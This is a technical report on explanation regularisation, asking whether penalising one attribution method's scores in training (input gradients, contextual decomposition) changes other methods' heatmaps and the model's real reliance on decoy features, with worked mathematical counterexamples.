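# Whether constraining one attribution method changes what other attribution methods show

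## Attribution methods, and what it means to constrain one

An attribution method scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, for its part in a model's output. Researchers developed these methods to inspect neural networks after training, and for images they usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Some now also use the scores during training. They add a term called an explanation penalty to the training loss (the quantity that training minimises). The penalty grows when the scores depart from what a person specified, for instance when a heatmap highlights a part of the image that the person considers irrelevant. It acts on the scores of one attribution method. Whether it also changes other methods' scores and whether it changes the model's behaviour are separate questions.

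In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, so the network could predict the digit from the shade alone. A planted feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data, is called a decoy. Heatmaps from two attribution methods, input gradients and LIME (both explained below), highlighted the square. Ross and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty on the input gradients inside the square. If the new network's gradient heatmap no longer shows the square, does its LIME heatmap still show it? Does changing the square's shade still change the predicted digit?

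The case for such penalties, as Ross and colleagues state it, is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should bring the behaviour into line. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) still describes the technique, under the name "attribution regularization", as a way to make a model rely less on noise and irrelevant features. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, object that earlier analyses looked mainly at the scores that the penalty had trained. They argue that those scores must change if the model is to rely on different features, but that such a change is not enough, because training may have satisfied the penalty while the model goes on using the same features.

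Attribution methods differ in what their scores measure. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) distinguishes methods that measure how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input from methods that divide up the difference between the output at the input and at a baseline. Other methods remove parts of the input and record the effect, and a few measure only how information moves inside the network. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$.

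### Scores from gradients

The **input gradient** is the simplest method. It scores feature $i$ by the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, or its magnitude, which measures local sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the scores for all features. Ross and colleagues note that the gradient can be close to zero when the input lies far from the model's decision boundary, even for features that matter.

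*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example of this weakness, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though setting $x$ back to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. A penalty on the gradient at $x = 2$ would also be zero.

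**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$ (*Robust Explainability*, 2021). In a linear model, this product is the weight times the feature value, which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to zero. The method therefore estimates each feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. But it uses the slope at a single point, so in the example above it still gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. A feature whose value is already zero, such as a black pixel, scores zero however the model treats it.

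**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is often a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is one half and the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. This equals the full change in the output because the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The drawbacks are that computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations and that the scores depend on the chosen baseline.

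**Grad-CAM** applies to convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and so produce grids of activations called feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and form the map

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

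Grad-CAM is similar to gradient times input, but uses feature maps in place of pixels and pooled gradients in place of individual ones. The map is coarse ($14 \times 14$ cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used), and the ReLU discards evidence against the class. In their example photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps were very similar to those made by covering patches of the image one at a time, and took a small fraction of the computation.

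### Scores from removing features

**LIME** needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and make many altered copies with a random selection of the pieces greyed out or deleted. They run the model $f$ on each copy and fit a linear function $g$ to the outputs by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists the pieces it still contains, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, and a limit on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short. A piece's score measures the effect of removing it, averaged over many copies in which other pieces are missing too.

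**SHAP** also measures removal but fixes the averaging by a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of feature $i$ as its Shapley value,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when $i$ arrives, and average over all orders of arrival. The exact sum runs over every subset of the other features, so in practice people sample subsets or fit a regression like LIME's with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. They also commonly assume that features are independent. The assumption matters for decoys. Under the exact definition, a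 feature that the model ignores can still get a non-zero score if it carries information about a feature that the model uses.

Greying out patches of an image or deleting words from a sentence may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a model's score can drop for that reason alone.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two reasonable methods disagree about a function of two variables, with no penalty or training involved. The function is $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley rule with the same baseline attributes one half to each variable, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second variable is changed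 from zero to its actual value, whichever variable that is. Setting either variable alone to zero reduces the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one of the two attributions. Disagreement between heatmaps is therefore ordinary, and finding out what a penalty did requires comparing each method's results before and after the penalty is applied.

### Scores from inside the network

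**Contextual decomposition** scores a group of features chosen by the user, such as the pixels of the grey square. During the forward pass, it splits each layer's activations into two parts that sum to the original values, $\beta$ for what comes from the group and $\gamma$ for everything else. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) gives the rules for the split. A linear or convolutional layer multiplies $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by its weights separately and divides its bias between them in proportion to their absolute sizes. At a ReLU, the new $\beta$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ and the new $\gamma$ is the rest of the true activation. The final $\beta$ is the group's contribution to the class score. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline. If a unit has $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -3$, its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ and no gradient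 flows through it, but the rule still credits the group with $2$ and the rest of the input with $-2$.

The remaining methods are specific to transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. In every layer, it updates each vector by mixing in the vectors at other positions, and the attention weights set the proportions of the mix. Many classifiers add a special token to the input and compute the prediction from that token's final vector.

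**Top-layer attention** uses this special token's attention weights on each position in the last layer, averaged over the layer's heads, or parallel sets of weights. By that layer, though, the vector at each position no longer represents only the word there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the problem on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and correlated these changes with the special token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, slightly negative in the third and 0.29 in the last.

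**Attention rollout** is one of their two remedies. It follows attention down to the input by multiplying the matrices of all layers. Each layer of a transformer also adds its input to its output, so the method first mixes every attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The row of $R$ for the special token holds the scores. On the verb task, the correlation at the last layer rose to 0.71. On a sentiment classifier, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for plain attention. The gain on the verb task may therefore not generalize well. Rollout also leaves out most of what the network computes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through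 attention, not of how the hidden vectors evolve, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that its scores are the same whichever class is being explained. Both attention methods track where information could have come from, and neither measures sensitivity, contribution or removal.

**DecompX** (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) follows the model's computation most completely. It writes the vector at every position as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts separately through all layers and the final classifier. It approximates each nonlinear activation function with a straight line through the origin that gives the right value at the current input, so the parts still add up. The score for class $c$ is then a sum over tokens, $y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k}$, whose terms can be positive or negative. ALTI,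 an intermediate method, measures each token's contribution within a layer more carefully than attention weights do but still combines the layers by rollout. Modarressi and colleagues compared the methods on a sentiment task by masking the tokens that each ranked highest. Average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX's ranking, compared with 57.7% with ALTI's and 64.5% with that of integrated gradients, which suggests that DecompX found more of the words the classifier needed.

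The word "local" causes some confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In the Taylor framework, it refers to tiny changes in the input. Ferreira and colleagues use it for methods based on a single layer, such as top-layer attention, and call the others "global". This report uses "local sensitivity" for the first meaning, and replaces Ferreira and colleagues' "local" and "global" with "single-layer" and "whole-model".

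### Putting the scores into the loss

Nearly all the training procedures discussed here have the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The task loss is small when the model predicts the right labels. The explanation loss is small when the attribution scores are close to a target that a person supplied, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. The target usually comes from an annotation mask, which marks the parts of an input that a person considers relevant or irrelevant.

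The guided method is the one whose scores enter $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$. A held-out method is one used only to examine the trained model. For example, in *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) penalised contextual decomposition scores and then looked at Grad-CAM maps, so contextual decomposition was the guided method and Grad-CAM was held out.

The amount of computation a method needs largely determines whether it serves as a guide, because training has to recompute the scores at every step. The scores must also be differentiable. On the digit images, Ross and colleagues took 0.000045 seconds to compute an input gradient and 1.54 seconds to compute a LIME explanation. Penalties on gradients add further computation because the optimiser then needs the gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues chose contextual decomposition partly to avoid this, since it is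 computed during the forward pass. LIME, SHAP and DecompX mostly appear as held-out methods.

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. It is usually set to the value that gives the best accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same decoy, that value may well leave the model using the decoy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are roughly equal in size. If $\lambda$ is much higher, the task loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing.

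One can ask for small scores in irrelevant regions or for large scores in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues considered both and chose the first. Their explanation loss is

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$, and the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where feature $d$ should not matter for that example and 0 elsewhere. They reasoned that gradients for relevant features ought to be small when an input lies far from the decision boundary, and that nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Rieger and colleagues likewise set a target of zero for the coloured patches that appear in many photographs of harmless skin lesions.

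Ferreira and colleagues studied the other kind of target, in which the scores should match people's highlighting of the words that justify a label. For attention, they divided a total of 1 evenly among the highlighted words. Because attention weights sum to 1, rewarding weight on the highlighted words is equivalent to penalising weight on the rest. With gradients, the two differ. A penalty sets a target of zero, which means that the output should not depend on the penalised region, and leaves the model free to use anything outside it. A target of one fifth for each of five highlighted words does not correspond to a clear behaviour, because it does not specify how much the output should change when one of the words changes.

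### What may change and what may not

Reliance is how much a model's output depends on a feature, as shown by how the output changes when the feature does. A counterfactual test measures this directly by running the model on an input and on a copy with one feature changed, then comparing the two outputs. For the digits, the edit could be a new shade for the square. LIME and SHAP also run the model on altered inputs, so held-out methods and counterfactual tests are not completely distinct. However, LIME and SHAP average over many alterations, most of which change several features at once.

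Suppose a penalty has worked in the narrow sense that the guided method's scores now match the target. The table lists what else an investigator might find, using the grey square as the example and LIME as the held-out method.

| | Output responds less to edits of the feature | Output responds to edits as before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Held-out scores move too** | LIME no longer highlights the square, and repainting it rarely changes the predicted digit | LIME no longer highlights the square, but repainting it still changes the predicted digit |
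| **Held-out scores stay put** | LIME still highlights the square, but repainting it rarely changes the predicted digit | LIME still highlights the square, and repainting it still changes the predicted digit |

If the guided method's scores change without a matching change in reliance, the change is explanation-specific. The right-hand column shows this pattern, provided the edit is a fair test of reliance.

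Real results seldom fit cleanly into one cell. Held-out methods may disagree with one another, and both movement and response are matters of degree. Scores also differ between two unpenalised networks trained the same way from different random starting parameters. Ferreira and colleagues therefore first correlated the scores of pairs of unpenalised models, then used that level of agreement as the baseline for judging how far a penalty had moved each method's scores.

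## When a zero under one method implies a zero under another

Suppose an explanation penalty succeeds completely, so that the guided method scores a decoy zero. For functions of two variables, we can work out by hand whether other methods must then score the decoy zero too, and whether the output must stop responding to it. In the examples below, $x_2$ is the decoy, and methods that need a baseline use zero.

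### Linear models

In $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$ at every input. If $w_2 = 0$, the function does not depend on $x_2$, so gradient times input and integrated gradients both give $w_2x_2 = 0$, and removing or editing $x_2$ does not change the output.

Penalties also work best here. Suppose the decoy $x_2$ equals the genuine feature $x_1$ in every training example. The task loss then depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so even a very light penalty on $w_2^2$ shifts all the weight to $x_1$ without reducing accuracy.

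On a linear model, a feature with a zero input gradient also scores zero under gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, but the reverse does not hold. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that the gradient returns the weights, while the other four methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a feature whose value is zero scores zero under them even if its weight is not zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a formula for the capital that two investments yield after ten years, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. If someone puts 1000 into the first and 10 into the second, the gradients are 1.05 and 10 but the contributions are 1050 and 100. Gradients and contributions rank these investments in opposite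 orders, though both would be zero for an investment with zero weight.

SHAP can break even this agreement, because its exact definition gives credit to features the model ignores if they carry information about features it uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this the conditional version and contrasts it with a marginal version, which fills in missing features without regard to those present. The two agree only when features are independent. Suppose $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, with mean $\mu$. In the conditional version, learning $x_2$ first moves the expected output from $\mu$ to $x_1$, because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, while learning it second changes nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders, so $x_2$ receives $(x_1 - \mu)/2$, half the credit, even though it has zero weight. The marginal version gives $x_2$ zero, and the most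 widely used SHAP software uses this version, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

### One derivative, averaged over different points

In nonlinear models, one method can assign $x_2$ zero when another does not, because the methods evaluate the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_2$ at different points. The baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$ are opposite corners of a square.

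- The input gradient is the derivative at the input corner alone.
- Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the diagonal.
- Removing $x_2$ changes the output by the average derivative along the edge where $x_1$ stays at 1, a formula that Ancona and colleagues give for any number of features.
- The Shapley value with a fixed baseline averages that edge with the opposite one, where $x_1$ is 0.

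A linear model has the same derivative everywhere, so all these averages are equal. In any other model, a zero means only that the derivative averages to zero over the points that method uses. Han and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind in their no-free-lunch theorem. No matter how well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood of an input, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear fit to the whole function.

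### Flat at the data and steep in between

Let $f = x_1 + s(20(x_2 - 0.5))$, where $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function and $x_2$ is 0 or 1 in the data, for example to mark a patch as absent or present. The second term is a smooth step with slope $20\,s(1-s)$, which is about 0.0009 at both $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ but reaches 5 halfway between them. Switching $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.9999.

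Methods that use the slope at a single point miss the step in $x_2$, so a heatmap of input gradients would show almost nothing there. Integrated gradients gives 0.9999 at $x_2 = 1$, because it adds up the slope along the path from the baseline, and 0 at $x_2 = 0$, because the feature is already at its baseline. Removal and the Shapley value must give the same two numbers, because $f$ is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. In such an additive model the derivative in $x_2$ does not depend on $x_1$, so averaging it along the diagonal or along an edge gives the same result. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the corresponding formula for Shapley values.

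The step also adds almost nothing to an explanation penalty. Ross and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1000 in most of their experiments. With that weight, a penalty on the squared gradient of $f$ is $1000 \times 0.0009^2$, or about 0.0008 per example. A linear term with the same effect on the output, $0.9999\,x_2$, would add about 1000. The penalty therefore strongly discourages a linear dependence on the decoy but barely discourages a step. Making the step steeper reduces the penalty further. If 10 replaces 20 in the formula, the slope at the data points is about 0.07. With 40 it is about 0.00000008. The effect of switching $x_2$ stays close to 1 for all three values.

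Ross and colleagues penalized the gradient of the log probabilities, not of the output itself. Taking logarithms undoes the flattening from converting scores into probabilities, but not the flattening in units deeper inside the network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) accordingly describes this penalty as more stable than one on the plain gradient but still subject to saturation, meaning that the gradient can vanish for features that matter.

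Trained networks can end up in a similar state. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) fitted a three-layer network to points in a plane and penalised the gradient in the vertical coordinate, which they wanted the network to ignore. A network that ignored it would have a vertical decision boundary. The trained network's boundary was close to vertical near every training point but curved elsewhere, so the prediction still depended on the vertical coordinate. The boundary became straight only when they added a strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters, which makes the whole function smoother.

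### A zero integral with a steep slope

The reverse failure is just as easy to construct. Let $f = x_1 + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with $x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of 0. The sine term is zero at both points, so integrated gradients, removal and the Shapley value all give $x_2$ a score of zero. For integrated gradients, this happens because the positive and negative slopes along the path cancel. But the gradient with respect to $x_2$ at the input is $2\pi \approx 6.28$. A penalty on the integrated gradients score of $x_2$ would be zero here despite that gradient.

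Whether the zero is misleading depends on which values $x_2$ can take. If $x_2$ is always 0 or 1, the output never responds to it, and the large gradient describes inputs that do not occur. If $x_2$ is a pixel's brightness, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 lowers the output by 1, so the zero is misleading. Han and colleagues use sine functions to make the same point about LIME, SHAP and occlusion (removing one feature at a time). These methods switch features fully on or off, so they cannot detect a feature's effect when the function has the same value at both settings.

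Han and colleagues found a matching division in a trained network with three hidden layers that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 test inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, the prediction changed least with the rankings from LIME, SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. When they added random noise instead, it changed least with the rankings from the input gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. A low score was thus most reliable for the kind of edit that the method itself makes.

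### Features that stand in for each other

In the step and the sine, each feature acts separately. When features interact, the methods that measure finite changes begin to disagree among themselves.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$. Both gradients are zero because the function is flat wherever the sum exceeds 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, though removing both takes it to 0. Along the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output rises until each feature reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, as does the Shapley value. LIME also gives both features positive coefficients if some of its altered copies have both features missing.

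This pattern is a realistic worry for decoys because they are designed to be redundant with the genuine evidence in the training data. Let $x_1$ be a clearly written digit and $x_2$ a square of the matching shade. At $(1,1)$, a penalty on the gradient of $x_2$ is zero, and repainting the square doesn't change the output while the digit is legible. But at $(0,1)$, where the digit is missing, the decoy alone still produces an output of 1. A counterfactual test that edits one feature at a time in ordinary images would miss this dependence.

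Even more of the methods can give zero at once. *IG2* (2024) uses the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3,3)$. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ the two features are always equal, so $x_1$ always exceeds $x_2 - 1$ and the derivative in $x_2$ is zero along the whole path. The gradient, integrated gradients and the removal of $x_2$ therefore all give zero for $x_2$. Its Shapley value is 1, because adding $x_2$ before $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 2 and adding it afterwards changes nothing. Raising $x_2$ from 3 to 5 also raises the output, from 3 to 4.

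The table shows the scores for $x_2$ in each example, together with an edit that reveals the dependence.

| Function and input | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Removing $x_2$ | Shapley value | Edit that changes the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step, $x_2 = 1$ | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | $x_2$ to 0: falls by 0.9999 |
| Step, $x_2 = 0$ | 0.0009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $x_2$ to 1: rises by 0.9999 |
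| Sine, $x_2 = 1$ | 6.28 | 6.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $x_2$ to 0.75: falls by 1 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | both to 0: falls by 1 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3,3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $x_2$ to 5: rises by 1 |

### Grad-CAM and contextual decomposition

Han and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that do not fit their common framework, and its zeros have several causes of their own.

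Averaging gradients can produce a blank heatmap even when removing individual activations would change the class score. For example, suppose a single feature map has two cells with activations 3 and 1, and the score is the first activation minus the second. The gradients are $+1$ and $-1$, so the averaged weight is 0 and the heatmap is blank. But setting the first cell to zero lowers the score from 2 to $-1$, and setting the second to zero raises it to 3.

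Averaging can also produce the opposite error. With the same activations and gradients of 0 and 2, the average weight is 1 and the map shows 3 and 1. The brighter cell has no influence on the score. A penalty could therefore remove a model's dependence on a region while Grad-CAM still highlights it. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. Their method, HiResCAM, gives 3 and $-1$ in the first example and 0 and 2 in the second. In chest scans, they found cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

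The problem does not arise in the many networks, including standard ResNets, that average each feature map over all its cells and then apply one linear layer. In these networks, the gradient is the same in every cell of a map, and Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer equals HiResCAM up to scale.

The final ReLU is another cause. If the feature maps sum to $-4$ in some cell, the heatmap shows 0 there, as it would for a cell with no influence. For example, a network trained on the skin-lesion photographs may treat a coloured patch as evidence against cancer. The Grad-CAM map for "cancer" would then be blank over the patch, although covering the patch would raise the cancer score. The usual rescaling of each map to run from 0 to 1 loses more information, because halving the network's dependence on every region leaves the picture unchanged.

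A third cause is that the earlier layers move information across the image. Each convolution mixes neighbouring pixels, so after many layers a cell can contain information from far away. Grad-CAM still draws each cell's value over the part of the image beneath it when it enlarges the grid into a heatmap. Suppose an image has two pixels $(p_1, p_2)$ and a filter copies each pixel one place to the right, so that the feature map is $(0, p_1)$. If the score is the sum of the map's cells, Grad-CAM highlights the second pixel and shows nothing over the first, even though the score depends only on the first. A model can therefore still use pixels inside an annotation mask when a penalty has blanked the Grad-CAM map there.

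Contextual decomposition can also misstate a region's effect at each ReLU. Suppose the masked region contributes $\beta = -1$ to a unit and the rest of the input contributes $\gamma = 2$. The unit's output is 1, but the rule gives the region $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ and credits everything to the rest. Without the region, the output would be 2, so the region scores zero even though it lowers the output by 1. The opposite error occurs in the earlier example, where the rule credited the group with 2 but removing the group leaves the unit's output at 0.

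### Conditions that favour transfer

A model that is close to linear seems the safest case, but closeness in the output values is not enough. Take

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - \frac{\sin(20\pi x_2)}{20\pi}.$$

This function never differs from $x_1 + x_2$ by more than 0.016, yet its derivative in $x_2$, $1 - \cos(20\pi x_2)$, is exactly zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In the training images used by Ross and colleagues, the grey squares have ten evenly spaced shades, one for each digit. A network that responded to the shade as this function responds to $x_2$ would incur no gradient penalty on any training image, but its response to the shade would still be almost linear.

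How much the output can differ between the two ends depends on how fast the gradient can change. If the derivative in $x_2$ is zero at both 0 and 1 and changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x_2$, then its size at any point between them is at most $M$ times the distance to the nearer end. Integrating this bound over the interval shows that the output can differ by at most $M/4$ between the two ends. Guaranteeing that switching the feature changes the output by less than 0.1 therefore requires $M$ below 0.4. In the step function above, $M$ is about 38.

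Günther and colleagues derive a similar condition differently. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. The gradient at one input is informative if the model is known to be linear, but not if it may be any differentiable function, or even any differentiable function close to a linear one, because changing the function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input can give it any gradient there. Bounding the size of the gradient is not enough by itself. The gradient becomes informative if it also cannot change quickly, or if the recipient of the explanation knows that it stays nearly constant within some radius.

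Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models whose smoothness one can set directly. They derive a lower bound on how much the output moves when the irrelevant feature changes, even if the derivative in that feature is zero at every training point. The bound shrinks only as the functions become very smooth. Such smoothing can reduce accuracy because it also limits how the model responds to relevant features.

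A penalty can also make a gradient small by flattening the model as a whole. Heo and colleagues used images with a digit in one half and a decoy in the other, and measured the gradient in the decoy half of the training images. With a gradient penalty, its median size was 0.0023, which was 26% of the size in the digit half. With a method that controls the output over a whole range of decoy values, its median size was 6.7, which was 5% of the size in the digit half. The second network therefore depended less on the decoy relative to the digit, even though its absolute gradient was much larger. Test accuracy was 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 68.1% with the other method and 96.9% with both together.

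A second condition is where the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero. If it is zero along the whole straight path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients must be zero for $x_2$. If it is zero along the line on which only $x_2$ moves, no edit of $x_2$ within that range changes the output. Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, with $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3,3)$, the derivative is zero along the whole straight path, but raising $x_2$ above 4 changes the output. To guarantee that no edit changes the output, the derivative must be zero throughout the region that the edits can reach. Gradients, integrated gradients and marginal SHAP are then zero too.

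This is why training uses altered inputs as well as gradients. Heo and colleagues search for the change to the irrelevant features that raises the loss most and train the network to predict correctly despite it. They prove an upper bound on how far the output can then move, and the bound tightens as training covers more of the irrelevant features' possible values. Covering those values becomes harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. A linear example uses random changes instead of worst-case ones. It has $D$ irrelevant features that each predict the label perfectly in training, and one relevant feature that predicts it with noise of variance $1/K$. The irrelevant features keep $D/(D+K)$ of the total weight. With $K = 10$, that is 9% for one irrelevant feature and 91% for a hundred.

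Zeros also transfer when two methods share most of their computation, but this agreement carries little information. A zero gradient forces gradient times input to be zero. The same holds for one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Ancona and colleagues show that this form equals gradient times input in networks with only ReLU activations. If the input gradient is the guided method, blank maps from either of these methods follow mathematically from the zero gradient and give no further evidence about what the network relies on.

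A zero gradient can also imply a zero under integrated gradients. Hesse and colleagues study ReLU networks without bias terms, for which scaling the input by a factor $\alpha > 0$ scales the output by the same factor, $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient is the same at every point on the straight path from zero to the input. The average gradient along the path is therefore the gradient at the input, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. For example, one such network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(3,2)$, the gradient and integrated gradients both give $x_2$ a score of zero, even though raising $x_2$ to 5 raises the output from 3 to 5. Because the first zero implies the second in these networks, the two together count as one piece of evidence.

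## The first experiments: penalties on input gradients and contextual decomposition

Trained networks need not resemble the hand-built functions that show what a penalty can miss. The first evidence from trained networks comes from Ross and colleagues, who penalised input gradients, and Rieger and colleagues, who penalised contextual decomposition scores. Both groups learned something about their networks' behaviour by testing some of them on data in which the decoy no longer predicts the label, but they learned much less about held-out attribution methods.

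### What the gradient penalty measures

Ross and colleagues train a network by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ is their squared-gradient penalty from the first section. The last term, with $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, keeps the parameters small.

The premise that constraining an explanation constrains behaviour holds only if the explanation is faithful. Ross and colleagues regard input gradients as necessarily faithful because the gradient gives a linear approximation of the network at that input. But this approximation is good only for small changes, and the decoys in their experiments change by large amounts.

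The penalty also does not act on the gradient of the network's answer. It acts on the gradient of the log probabilities summed over all classes, which behaves differently. With two classes, let $p = s(z)$ be the probability of one of them, where $z$ is the logit (the network's score before the logistic function $s$ turns it into a probability). Since $\partial p/\partial x_d = p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x_d$,

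$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=\Big(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{1-p}\Big)\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d}=(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the factor $1-2p$ is zero, so the penalty is also zero, no matter how steeply the logit depends on the decoy. The table uses a decoy with a logit slope of 4.

| Probability $p$ | Gradient of $p$ | Gradient of the summed log probabilities | Penalty before weighting |
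| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | −1.60 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | −3.20 | 10.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.92 | 15.37 |

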